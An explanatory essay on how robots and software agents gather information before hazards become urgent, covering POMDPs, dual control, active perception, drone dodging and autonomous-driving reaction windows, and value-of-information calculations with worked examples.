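# Training agents to reduce their own uncertainty before it becomes urgent

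## What it means for an agent to reduce uncertainty early

Robots and software agents often have to act without knowing something that matters, such as whether a door is locked or what is behind a parked van. They can find out while there is still time to use the answer, or carry on and deal with problems as they appear. Engineers have studied this choice since about 1960, first in control theory, the engineering of systems that steer machines by feedback, and later in robot vision and in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

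For example, a delivery robot carrying a parcel might start at one end of a corridor. It must go through a door ten steps away that may be locked, and the only key hangs on a hook beside the robot's starting point. The robot can't tell whether the door is locked until it tries the handle.

The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it has observed. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights. The reward is a number that the robot receives at each step, say 1 for delivering the parcel and 0 otherwise, and training favours policies that collect more reward over the long run. Discounting makes later rewards count for less. The designer picks a factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. A delivery that takes thirty steps, because the robot had to go back for the key, is therefore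 worth less than one that takes ten. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) interprets the discounted sum as the total reward the agent would expect if its run had probability 1 − γ of ending at each step.

The robot also needs some way to represent what it does not know. Its belief is a set of probabilities, one for each possible state of the world: perhaps 70% that the door is open and 30% that it is locked. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is the standard model of a sequential decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state. It lists the possible states and actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a turns state s into s′, and the rewards. To these it adds the possible observations and the probability O(s′, a, o) of observing o after action a has led to s′. A new belief b′ then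 follows from the old belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with a robot in a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look identical. When the robot tries to move east, it succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes west. It starts with a belief of one third on each of the first, second and fourth cells. After one move east without seeing the goal, those beliefs are 10%, 45% and 45%. After a second, they are 10%, 16% and 74%, so the robot can tell that it is probably in the fourth cell even though that cell looks the same as the first and second.

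In a POMDP, any action can both change the world and give the agent information, so there is no separate category for information-gathering actions. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves forward and may learn from the resulting crash that it was in a dead end. An action gathers information, in this sense, if its benefit comes at least partly from what the agent learns by taking it.

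### Reaction, caution and probing

The robot in the corridor can handle the lock in three ways. It can react, by walking to the door, finding it locked and going back for the key. It can be cautious and take the key whether or not the door is locked, which limits the harm that its uncertainty can do but teaches it nothing about the lock until it arrives. Or, if there is a status panel next to the hook or a porter within earshot, it can probe, by checking before it leaves and taking the key only if it needs it. Probing reduces the uncertainty so that the robot can make better decisions later. It is not always the best option, because taking the key may require less effort than checking.

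Caution and probing are easy to confuse because both happen early, but they can require opposite actions. Control theorists worked this out under the name dual control, which *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) traces to A. A. Feldbaum's papers of 1960 and 1961. Feldbaum observed that a controller acting on an uncertain process has to steer the process and also disturb it a little to learn about it.

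Klenske and Hennig's toy problem shows the conflict in a few symbols. A system has a position x, and the controller wants to bring it to zero by a push u. The next position is ax + bu plus random noise, and b, the strength of the push, is uncertain, with estimate μ and variance σ². Large pushes carry a cost, weighted by U. A controller that treats its estimate as the truth chooses

u = −aμx / (U + μ²)

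and a cautious controller, which minimises the expected cost of the next step, chooses

u = −aμx / (U + σ² + μ²).

The extra σ² shrinks the push when the uncertainty is large. That is sensible for one step, but a small push gives little information about b. After a push u, the variance of b falls to σ²Q / (u²σ² + Q), where Q is the variance of the noise. If a, μ, x, U and Q are all 1 and σ² is 8, the overconfident controller pushes with force 0.5 and cuts the variance from 8 to about 2.7, largely as a side effect. The cautious one pushes with force 0.1 and only cuts the variance to about 7.4. As σ² grows, the cautious push goes to zero and the controller neither acts nor learns. Control theorists call this failure the turn-off phenomenon.

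Deliberate probing appears only when the controller plans at least two steps ahead, because information gained on the last step can't improve any later decision. Klenske and Hennig computed the two-step case by sampling and found the lowest expected cost on either side of a zero push, which means that some push in either direction was worth making for the information it would reveal.

Looking further ahead does not help if no available action can make the agent's belief more precise. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) gives an example in which a sensor measures a position with some error and the agent may stay at 0 or move to 2. If the error is the same everywhere, both actions are equally informative, and an agent seeking information has no reason to prefer one. If the error variance grows with distance as 1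 + x², staying yields about 0.55 nats of information (a nat is a unit like the bit, based on natural logarithms) and moving yields 0.17. Corva's everyday comparisons are a person who steps up to a sign to make out the words, or who turns on the lamp before hunting for something in a dark room. If the delivery robot has no panel and no porter, nothing it does at the start will change its belief about the lock, so its only early response is caution.

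### When uncertainty becomes urgent

Exposure is the moment when the agent can first perceive a hidden hazard. In the corridor, this happens when the robot tries the handle. The reaction window runs from exposure to the harm that would follow if the agent did nothing. The last safe moment is the latest time at which some available action still prevents that harm. Anticipation is a change in behaviour before exposure, through either caution or probing, and reaction is a change after it.

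Suppose the robot must have the parcel at the door, and a way through, by step 20. It tries the handle at step 10, which leaves a reaction window of ten steps, but fetching the key takes twenty. The last safe moment was step 5, when the robot could still have turned round, collected the key and arrived on time. Nothing perceptible happened at that step. If the deadline were step 30, the last safe moment would be step 10, the same as exposure, and a robot that turned back at once would just make it.

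Uncertainty becomes urgent when the agent has only just enough time to get an answer before it can no longer act safely. If it waits any longer, it must act on what it already believes. "Early" means before that point, so it may still be early for an agent that can check quickly when the same question is already urgent for one that can't.

Driving research has formal versions of these ideas. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) works backwards from a recorded collision to the moment when even hard braking or an emergency lane change could no longer avoid it, and asks whether a safety metric raised the alarm before then. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) describes a "time to maneuver", the latest time at which a given manoeuvre still avoids a collision, and takes the maximum over the available manoeuvres:

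time to react = max (time to brake, time to steer, time to accelerate hard)

The last safe moment is the same deadline that the driving formula calculates, but with a wider choice of actions. The formula takes the paths of both vehicles as given, so it applies only to a hazard that has already been located. A driver also has a last safe moment for avoiding a pedestrian hidden behind a van, and it can pass before the pedestrian becomes visible. Tests with visible obstacles, such as *ReactBench-AD* (2026), where a car would hit the inserted object within 0.5 to 2 seconds, cover only the reaction window.

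### Looking, and moving things in order to look

In the 1980s, most work on machine perception started from an image that somebody had already taken. *Active Perception* (Bajcsy, 1988) argued that perception is a kind of searching: "We do not just see, we look." It treated perception as a problem of controlling how data are collected. Software interprets a picture from a robot's camera, and whatever remains unclear determines where the camera points, how it focuses or where it moves for the next picture.

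This resembles ordinary feedback control, but Bajcsy (1989), in *Active Perception and Exploratory Robotics*, explained that it is harder because the feedback comes from features that software has extracted and no complete description of the system's state is available. Any designer of such a system still has to answer two questions from the same paper: does the system need more data to be accurate enough, and does it have the resources to collect them?

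Nearly thirty years later, *Revisiting active perception* (Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, 2017) tightened the definition. An active perceiver has a reason to sense, and it uses that reason to decide what to sense, and how, when and where. The reason is essential and comes from an expectation about the world that sensing can test, so a fixed scanning routine does not qualify. The paper's example is a robot making a Greek salad in a cluttered kitchen. The robot needs a knife, so it scans the places where one is likely to be. If it finds none, it moves to get another view or shifts the bowl that may be hiding the knife.

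*Active Visual Perception* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar boundary. A robot following a route constantly receives new images as a by-product of moving, but its perception is active when it chooses an action partly for the evidence it expects to gain. By that standard, the delivery robot that walks up and discovers the lock has gained information without active perception, while a glance at the status panel would count as active.

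Roboticists call shifting the bowl interactive perception, which *Interactive Perception* (Bohg, Hausman and colleagues, 2016) defines as using forceful contact with the world to make perception easier. Most active perception changes the viewpoint or the camera settings, but a robot using interactive perception can change the scene itself, or press and slide along a surface to feel what it is made of. The robot needs contact to learn some facts, such as weight and softness, which do not show in a photograph. Bajcsy argued in 1989 that vision alone generally cannot determine whether two touching objects can be separated. Looking at the corridor door does not reveal whether it is locked either, so somebody has to try the handle or consult a source that already has the answer.

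Bohg and colleagues cite an experiment by the psychologist James Gibson in which people had to find a reference object among irregular shapes. They were right 49% of the time with a single image, 72% when they watched the objects rotate, and 99% when they could hold and turn them. The figures show how much a fixed picture leaves out, but not how much touch and control over the rotation each contributed, because the last step added both.

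*Poke and Strike* (2025) describes a robot system that learns about an object before striking it. One policy moves the object in ways that reveal the physical properties relevant to the task, while an estimator tracks those properties and its uncertainty about them. When the uncertainty falls below a threshold, a separate policy performs the task using the last estimate. Most general-purpose robots cannot do this yet. The AEI Team's survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists the lack of active perception among the weaknesses of today's language-conditioned robot policies. It also lists gathering missing information among the abilities needed for the next level of autonomy, and reports no evidence that any system sustains that level unattended across a broad domain.

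### Exploring in training and finding out afterwards

The word "exploration" covers two largely separate activities. During training, an agent tries unfamiliar actions so that the learning algorithm can discover which ones earn reward. Designers often encourage this with a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for novel or surprising experience. After training, an agent explores by gathering information about a new situation, such as checking whether a door in an unfamiliar building is locked. Its weights are usually fixed by then, so it checks the lock only if the policy it learned includes checking. Even extensive exploration during training can produce a policy that never gathers information before acting.

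*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) describes an imaginary robot zookeeper that must find the otters. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map at the entrance. It can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so the best policy there is to follow the map without peeking. But it may misread the maps in new zoos. If it reads fewer than 95% of them correctly, peeking would work better, but training has given it no reason to peek.

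Ghosh and colleagues found the same pattern in a real experiment. An agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture, guessing until it was right and losing a point for each wrong guess. On new pictures, the trained agent either answered correctly at once or kept repeating the same wrong answer. A variant that worked down its list of candidates did better on new pictures, although the two had identical scores in training. Ghosh and colleagues argue that limited training makes even a fully visible world partially observable. The picture contains the answer, but the agent cannot be sure that it reads the picture correctly, and the best policy has to allow for that uncertainty.

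Language-model agents can explore less as they get better at their tasks. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models in text-based worlds that included a household and a science laboratory, rewarding only task success. The average success rate of one model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 23.4% to 73.9%. The researchers also gave the models up to 100 steps to explore without a task and measured coverage, the share of important places, objects and functions each model discovered. Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8%. When task-trained agents failed, 1.0% of their behaviour was information-seeking, compared with 7.5% for agents whose training had also rewarded exploration. The deficit is not universal, since Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model tested without further training, reached 89.5% coverage.

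The choice of training problems may matter as much as the reward. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) tests the hypothesis that an agent rewarded only for its task will still gather information if situations recur, the agent has a memory, and its horizon is long enough for it to benefit from the information. Another approach is to train agents on many related situations, each with something to find out. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) identifies a circular difficulty in this approach, using the example of an agent that cooks in one kitchen after another and then in a new one. The agent cannot learn to cook until it has opened the right drawers, but it cannot tell which drawers were worth opening until it can cook.

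A good training score is therefore weak evidence of what an agent will do in front of an unfamiliar door. It doesn't show whether the agent anticipates trouble or reacts late, or how far fast reactions can replace foresight when the last safe moment to act sometimes passes before there is anything to react to. It is also unclear how to measure anticipatory caution, because an agent that slows down for a possible hidden hazard may look just like one that is always slow.

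## When a fast reaction is enough and when it comes too late

After noticing a hazard, an agent has to react and then stop, swerve or fly out of the way. A faster reaction doesn't shorten the maneuver, so speed can replace foresight less when the maneuver takes up more of the available time.

### Dodging an obstacle

The simplest case is a robot heading straight for one stationary obstacle. Falanga, Kim and Scaramuzza (2019), in *How Fast Is Too Fast?*, considered a robot that must reach its destination as soon as possible and so cannot slow down, only move sideways. Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, give the resulting limit on its forward speed as

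v_max = R / (t_lat + 2√(R_sum / a))

R is the distance at which the sensors detect the obstacle. The latency, t_lat, is the delay between detecting it and issuing the command to dodge. R_sum is the robot's radius plus the obstacle's, which is how far sideways the robot must move if it is heading for the obstacle's centre. The robot's sideways acceleration is a.

The formula comes from comparing the time until the robot reaches the obstacle with the time it needs to avoid it. At speed v, the robot reaches the obstacle after R/v seconds. To avoid it, the robot must react and then move sideways by R_sum, speeding up for the first half of that distance and braking for the second. Each half takes √(R_sum/a) seconds, which gives the factor of 2.

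With R = 2 m, R_sum = 0.8 m and a = 10 m/s², the sideways move takes 0.57 seconds. An ordinary single camera with a latency of 26 ms allows a top speed of 3.38 m/s. An event camera, whose pixels send a signal whenever the brightness changes, has a latency of 7 ms and allows 3.49 m/s. Cutting the latency by nearly three quarters therefore raises the top speed by only 3%, and even a sensor with no latency would allow only 3.54 m/s. Detecting the obstacle from farther away helps far more. At a latency of 15 ms, doubling the detection range from 2 m to 4 m raises the top speed from 3.44 m/s to 6.89 m/s.

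The small benefit from lower latency depends on these particular numbers. If the robot could accelerate at 200 m/s², the sideways move would take 0.13 seconds, and the same change of camera would raise the limit from about 13.1 to 15.0 m/s. A very slow reaction would also matter, since half a second of latency would lower the original robot's limit to 1.9 m/s.

The formula gives an upper limit, and real systems fall short of it. In *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021), Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues flew a simulated drone at different speeds toward a pole that started 6 m away. Given perfect depth measurements, their neural-network policy avoided the pole every time at up to 7 m/s and in 60% of runs at 10 m/s. Two conventional planners began to fail above 5 m/s.

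Loquercio and colleagues also had the drones fly through a narrow gap, up to 5 m to one side, in a wall 10 m ahead. Of the two conventional planners, the one that took 19 ms to process its input failed every run, while the one that took 65 ms got through up to half the time at 5 m/s. Both changed course only when they were close to the wall, which was often too late. The neural network always succeeded at speeds up to 5 m/s. It also processed its input fastest, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of turning early from that of reacting quickly. But the 19 ms planner did worse than the 65 ms one, partly because it could choose only from a small set of manoeuvres.

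In a real forest, the same policy completed 8 of 10 flights at 7 m/s. Loquercio and colleagues attribute both failures to objects that entered the camera's view very late because the drone was turning fast. The range R in the formula therefore depends on where the sensor is pointing and what is in the way, as well as on the sensor itself.

### A drone that dodges thrown balls

Mandaokar and Rinner extended the analysis to obstacles that move. They also counted the time the software takes to decide that a detected object is a threat, which the earlier analysis had left out. Their critical distance, the closest point at which a dodge can begin and still guarantee clearance from a head-on obstacle, is

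d_crit = R_sum + v_c (t_lat + √(2R_sum / a))

where v_c is the speed at which drone and obstacle approach each other. The last term is the time needed to move R_sum sideways without stopping at the end. For a tennis ball closing at 14.6 m/s, the critical distance was 6.3 m.

In tests, a 2 kg drone with a small radar and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, avoided an approaching ball in all 20 indoor flights on a safety tether and all 39 untethered manoeuvres outdoors, at closing speeds of up to 14.6 m/s. Processing one radar frame took 13.65 ms. Indoors, the median time to decide on a dodge was 61 ms and the dodge itself took 0.33 seconds, so processing accounted for about 3% of the total.

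The University of Zurich's *Moving robot* describes an earlier drone with an event camera that could dodge a ball approaching from 3 m away at 10 m/s. Mandaokar and Rinner calculate that the event camera's processing is about 10 ms faster than their own, which changes the critical distance by only 0.15 m at their highest closing speed. Their radar triggered the dodge at 8.2 to 9.5 m on average when the drone hovered outdoors.

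The perfect record came from favourable conditions. None of the flights took place in smoke, where a stationary version of the system triggered for only 70% of tennis balls. In 5 of the 20 indoor flights, the drone started dodging inside the critical distance and still escaped, which is possible because the formula assumes a perfectly head-on throw. The balls also flew through open air, so a sensor with a longer range could detect them earlier, but the extra range would not help detect a pedestrian behind a parked van.

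### Braking for a pedestrian

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 5 m in front of a car that can brake at 8 m/s² and has no room to swerve. If the car is travelling at speed v and takes t seconds to react, it needs

vt + v² / (2 × 8)

metres to stop. With an instant reaction, it can stop within 5 m from 8.9 m/s. With a delay of half a second it can stop only from 5.8 m/s, because at that speed it covers 2.9 m before the brakes come on. A fast reaction is worth a lot here: it lets the car travel about half as fast again with the same safety.

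At 10 m/s (36 km/h), however, the car needs 6.25 m to stop even if it reacts instantly, so it would hit the pedestrian at about 4.5 m/s. Reacting quickly still makes the collision much less severe, since a car with a half-second delay would hit the pedestrian at the full 10 m/s, just as it began to brake. To avoid the collision, the driver would have had to start braking for the van at least 0.13 seconds before the pedestrian appeared, slowing the car to 8.9 m/s by that point.

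Better visibility also helps less than it does in the dodging case. With instant reactions, doubling the visible distance to 10 m raises the safe speed by 41%, from 8.9 to 12.6 m/s, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. For the same reason, a small reduction in speed shortens the braking distance by a larger percentage.

A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows how valuable a fast reaction can be. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child who had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an investigation, noting that the collision happened near an elementary school during drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries. According to its statement, quoted by Education Week (2026), the car detected the child immediately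 and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact.

If the braking was constant, a car that started from about 16 mph would have stopped in the same distance (17² − 6² is roughly 16²). This rough estimate uses Waymo's rounded figures and ignores the child's movement, but it suggests that a slightly slower approach could have prevented the collision when an immediate reaction did not. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that the vehicle had performed exactly as planned. That may be true of the braking, but it is harder to judge whether 17 mph was the right speed for that street at that time. Waymo's figures don't show whether the car had already slowed down for the school.

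### Testing whether a reaction could have worked

A collision record alone rarely shows whether the car reacted badly or could not have avoided the crash. *OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate these cases in simulation, by inserting a hidden pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle into recordings of real traffic and controlling exactly when it comes into view.

The timing is relative to a reference car, which follows the recorded route and responds to the recorded traffic but not to the inserted hazard. In one example, a pedestrian should meet the reference car 5.0 seconds into the recording, with a reaction window of 1.5 seconds, so exposure must come at 3.5 seconds. The program works backwards from the meeting point to find the first place on the pedestrian's route that would be visible from the reference car at that time. It then looks for a hidden starting position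 from which the pedestrian can pass both points on schedule, and a neural network trained on real traffic fills in the movement. Automatic checks reject any result in which the pedestrian appears before the planned exposure or the window is wrong by more than 0.2 seconds.

This lets the researchers repeat the same conflict with more or less warning. Such conflicts are very rare in the original recordings. Among 33,648 recordings, Ma and colleagues found three that met their conditions for the reference car.

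A search program then tries to save the reference car. It has a library of 1,316 manoeuvres that combine speeding up, holding speed or braking with staying in lane, swerving or changing lane. It simulates them on a model of the car and checks for collisions and departures from the road. The search begins once at exposure and once at the earlier time when the hazard would have been visible if the objects hiding it were transparent. Two of the possible labels matter most:

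- **Reactive:** at least one manoeuvre begun at exposure is safe.
- **Anticipatory:** no manoeuvre begun at exposure is safe, but at least one begun at the earlier time is.

If neither search succeeds, the case is unresolved.

The search program has everyone else's future movements, so "Reactive" means that a safe reaction existed, though a real driver might not have found it. With a bigger library, the search might find safe reactions in some cases labeled "Anticipatory". In the remaining cases, the label shows only that the last safe moment came before exposure. It doesn't show that a driver could have known about the hazard. No real car can see through a van, so the driver would have had to slow down for a pedestrian who might not be there.

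Ma and colleagues used the labels to check a common way of blaming collisions on blocked views. They ran PDM-Closed, a planner that proposes several paths and picks the best-scoring one, in 515 cases. In 56 of them, it hit the hazard when the view was blocked but avoided it when the blocking objects were transparent. In 35 of those 56, the reference car still had a safe manoeuvre after the hazard became visible. Seeing the hazard earlier would have prevented these 35 crashes, but a better reaction might have too. *ReactBench-AD* tests driving models for missed reactions to visible objects.

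A short delay removed every safe manoeuvre in some of the 484 cases labelled Reactive, but most did not require exceptional reflexes from a driver. The car could wait 0.3 seconds after exposure and still have a safe manoeuvre in 85% of cases, and 0.5 seconds in 78%.

Approach speed mattered more for the Anticipatory cases. When the researchers made the reference car 20% slower and generated the tests again, about half of the Anticipatory pedestrian and cyclist cases became Reactive, as did about a fifth of the vehicle cases. The label therefore depends on both the hazard and the car's approach speed. A driver who slows down a little for every parked van can turn many hazards that require foresight into ones that require only a normal reaction.

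### Slow driving against imagined hazards

Ma and colleagues tested five planners on the Anticipatory cases. Three share one set of hand-written driving rules. The basic version responds only to traffic it can detect, and the slow version aims for 30% of the basic version's desired speed. The third adds imaginary hazards near parked vehicles and crossing lanes and brakes for them. The other two planners are PDM-Closed and LatentDriver, a neural-network planner. The table gives the share of tests in which each planner hit the hazard and the median distance it covered in four seconds with the hazard removed.

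| Planner | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rules | 100%, 40.9 m | 100%, 42.8 m | 100%, 62.7 m |
| Slow driving | 11.6%, 23.9 m | 21.2%, 24.1 m | 11.1%, 36.7 m |
| Imagined hazards | 23.7%, 17.1 m | 32.6%, 20.8 m | 16.0%, 49.3 m |
| PDM-Closed | 83.8%, 41.1 m | 87.9%, 42.6 m | 69.4%, 60.8 m |
| LatentDriver | 73.9%, 45.6 m | 79.2%, 45.6 m | 90.3%, 63.7 m |

The basic-rules planner's 100% collision rate was almost guaranteed, because it drives much like the reference car and the search had found no safe reaction from the reference car's position. On the Reactive cases, the same planner hit only 6.5% of pedestrians and 3.7% of vehicles, although it hit 22.6% of cyclists. So a planner with no foresight can do well when there is time to react, whereas LatentDriver hit around 70% or more of the hazards in the same cases.

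Surprisingly, simply driving slowly led to fewer collisions than using the planner with imagined hazards, for all three kinds of hazard. It also covered more distance in the pedestrian and cyclist tests. The planner went farther only in the vehicle tests, 49.3 m against 36.7 m, but it had a few more collisions there.

Some of this advantage comes from arriving late, because a hazard that moves on a fixed timetable may already have crossed by the time a slow car gets there. For pedestrians and cyclists who start from a standstill, Ma and colleagues could compare the fixed timetable with a version in which the hazard waits for the car to approach. In 16 Anticipatory pedestrian tests, the slow planner hit no pedestrians on the fixed timetable and 12.5% of those who waited for the car. In 32 cyclist tests, its collision rate rose from about 6% on the fixed timetable to 22% when the cyclist waited.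 The slow planner was still safe by the standards of the table, but less safe than the fixed-timetable results suggested.

The results also don't show that reasoning about hidden hazards is a bad idea, since they come from one hand-written planner with one set of imagined hazards. Even where there was nothing to avoid, the slow planner covered about 40% less distance than the basic rules, which would be hard to accept on an ordinary journey. A driver with better judgement about which vans matter should lose less time.

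Earlier information helps only if the planner uses it. When the researchers made the blocking objects transparent, with no other change, a car following the basic rules hit 7.2% of pedestrians instead of all of them. LatentDriver's rate stayed at 73.9%, probably because it receives only a strip 80 m long and 20 m wide around the car, so a visible hazard could still be outside its input.

More time to react did not always help either. In a separate experiment, lengthening the reaction window from one second to three cut PDM-Closed's collision rate with cyclists from 59.1% to 5.5% but raised LatentDriver's by 16 percentage points. In the cases where LatentDriver escaped at one second and crashed at three, it was typically about a second ahead of the reference car and could pass in front of the cyclist. Its good results with short windows were partly luck, and the longer window also changed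 how the cyclist moved.

### Teaching a planner the safe manoeuvres

For every case it solves, the search produces a safe manoeuvre that can be used as a training example. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned LatentDriver on an equal mix of these manoeuvres and ordinary recorded driving. They compared the result with a copy fine-tuned for the same number of steps on recorded driving alone.

On 484 Reactive tests that neither copy had trained on, collisions with the hazard fell from 78.4% to 23.7%. The share of runs that met all the conditions for a safe response rose less, from 6.5% to 37.8%, because a run can avoid a collision and still not count, for example if the car drives so slowly that the hazard never starts moving.

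The improved planner was also slower. With the hazard removed, it covered 58.4 m in eight seconds, compared with 71.1 m for the other copy, and it hit other road users in 4.6% of tests, compared with 0.4%. To measure how much of the gain came from slowness, Ma and colleagues scaled down the other copy's movements until it covered the same distance. This achieved 57% of the reduction in collisions, so the remaining 43% came from something other than driving slowly everywhere. The slowed copy still rarely responded safely by the stricter measure.

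In replays of 148 natural encounters from the recordings, the rate of contact with the other road user rose from 3.4% to 23.4%, mostly because the planner slowed or stopped and the recorded vehicle behind could not respond. When the researchers let following vehicles brake after a short delay, the rate was 4.1%. Most of the increase was therefore an artefact of the replay, but following drivers often had to brake hard.

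This training made LatentDriver much better at reacting, but it is weak evidence about foresight because a reaction could still work in all 484 tests. A variant trained only on examples with the normal, blocked view lost a little of the benefit, with collisions at 26.9%, but covered 65.1 m and hesitated less. The examples of a car responding to a hazard before it was visible may have taught the planner to hold back without giving it a way to tell when that was necessary.

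### When speed can replace foresight

A reaction can substitute for foresight if the hazard becomes perceptible before the harm and the reaction window is at least as long as the latency plus the time the manoeuvre takes. Faster processing reduces only the latency. Once the manoeuvre alone takes longer than the window, as it does for the car at 10 m/s, even an instant reaction fails.

An agent can often satisfy this condition without predicting any particular hazard, by approaching slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. The slow planner collided least, even though it had no information about where pedestrians might be hidden. Its designer still had to consider hidden hazards when setting its speed before the drive. Contingency planning and safety filters apply similar caution during operation by ruling out actions that would leave no safe way to continue.

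Fast reactions reduce the time this kind of caution takes. The sooner a car starts braking, the faster it can pass the van with the same protection. That makes a better sensor or a faster computer worth buying, though neither removes the need to slow down.

The argument is harder to apply to actions that cannot be undone. Suppose the delivery robot has to drop its parcel down a one-way chute, and the label on the chute may be out of date. If it is the wrong chute, the robot finds out when somebody complains. The harm comes before exposure, so there is no reaction window, and responding faster to the complaint would not help. The robot can ask the porter or leave the parcel at the desk only before it lets go.

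When a software agent permanently deletes the only copy of a file, even a fast reaction comes too late. But permanence is often a design choice. If deleted files stay in a recycle bin for thirty days, the agent or its user can restore the file, as long as one of them notices within that time that it is missing.

An agent can sometimes avoid a harmful irreversible action by reacting to a warning. For example, the system might warn that no backup exists just before the agent confirms a deletion, giving it time to stop. But when an action is irreversible, the last safe moment to stop is at or before the action, so any sign of danger has to arrive by then. If none will appear by itself, the agent has to look for one.

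Driving is more like this than it seems. A car that passes the van at 10 m/s needs 6.25 m to stop, and over that distance its choice of speed is as irreversible as dropping the parcel. But the car can brake to a stop in just over a second, while the robot at the chute has no comparable way to undo a drop. This makes asking the porter more valuable, though it may still not be worth the delay if the label is almost certainly right and a lost parcel is easy to replace.

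## Calculating what early information is worth

Asking the porter is worth the trouble if the robot can expect to do enough better with the answer than without it. The value of information is that expected improvement, before subtracting the cost of asking. Ronald Howard set out the calculation in *Information Value Theory* (1966), with the example of a construction company deciding how much it would pay a spy to learn the lowest rival bid for a contract. If a is an action, o an answer that the agent might receive and U the payoff, the value is

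VOI = Σₒ Pr(o) · maxₐ E[U | a, o] − maxₐ E[U | a]

Here E[U | a, o] is the average payoff of action a once the agent knows o. The sum is the average payoff if the agent hears the answer and then chooses the best action. The term after the minus sign is the average payoff if it chooses the best action based on its present beliefs. The agent has to calculate the difference before it hears the answer, so it weights each possible answer by its probability.

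Lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, derive limits on the value of information from its definition. Information that would leave the decision unchanged is worth nothing, and no answer can be worth more than perfect information, which removes all the uncertainty. The value is never negative, since the agent can ignore the information. That last limit assumes the agent interprets the answer correctly. The imaginary zookeeper that misreads maps in unfamiliar zoos can do worse with a map than without one.

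### How many times to look

Kaelbling and colleagues use a small problem in which an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the prize door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time.

At even odds, opening a door is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45. After one listen, the agent is 85% sure which door is safe, and opening that door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If a second listen agrees with the first, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97%, and opening the door is worth about +6.7.

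For an agent that has to open one of the doors, the first listen is therefore worth 38.5, against a penalty of only 1. If the agent can also walk away with nothing, one listen is worth zero, because opening a door would still lose 6.5 on average and the agent would walk away whatever it heard. Two listens agree 74.5% of the time, and opening a door then gains 6.7 on average. Together, the two listens are worth about 5, against a penalty of 2. An agent that judges each listen separately would leave without listening and miss an average net gain of 3.

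A simple rule for how long to listen is to continue until one side leads by a fixed number. The table gives the results for an agent that always ends by opening a door.

| Required lead | Chance of the right door | Average listens | Net gain per door | Net gain per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 1 | −7.5 | −3.75 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 2.7 | 4.0 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.2 | 5.2 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 5.7 | 4.2 | 0.63 |

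An agent that will open only one door does best to wait for a lead of three. In Kaelbling and colleagues' version, the tiger moves at random after each door and the agent starts again, so listening also delays the next reward. They found that the best policy in this version is to stop listening at a lead of two. The rules rank in the same order without discounting, as the last column shows.

Looking therefore means giving up whatever else the agent could have done with the time, which is sometimes nothing. With two steps left, Kaelbling and colleagues' agent should listen even if it is already 99% sure where the tiger is. If it opened a door at once, the tiger would move and the agent could do nothing better with its last step than listen, so it may as well listen first.

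The agent has to listen more when its hearing is less accurate. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the accuracy from 85% to 65%, the agent needed a lead of five before opening a door. Reaching that lead takes about 15 listens on average, each of which loses a point, while opening the door at the end is worth only about 5 points. The agent listens anyway because the problem gives it no way to leave. If it could leave, it should do so at the start. Unreliable information can be not worth gathering even when a great deal is at stake.

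### When to look

When the delivery robot checks the door matters more than how often it checks. Suppose it can radio the porter from anywhere in the corridor, and the porter always knows whether the door is locked. Each step uses one unit of battery, and a call uses two units but takes no time. The door is ten steps away and has a 0.3 chance of being locked. For now, the robot may take the key only if it knows the door is locked.

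If the robot calls after k steps and the door is locked, it has to walk k steps back and then cover the same k steps again. Its expected extra cost is

2 + 0.3 × 2k = 2 + 0.6k

If the robot never calls, it has a 0.3 chance of walking 20 extra steps, or 6 on average. A call counts as 2 steps, so calling at the start reduces the average from 6 to 2. Calling after six steps brings the total to 5.6, which is still slightly better than not calling. After seven steps the total would be 6.2, so the robot should carry on and try the handle.

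Not counting the call itself, the answer is worth 6 − 0.6k. Its value falls to zero at the door, even though the porter is just as reliable there, because the robot has already walked the whole way from the key. The 6 is the expected loss from reacting late. If a spare key hung beside the door, the robot would lose nothing by finding out late, so early information would have no value.

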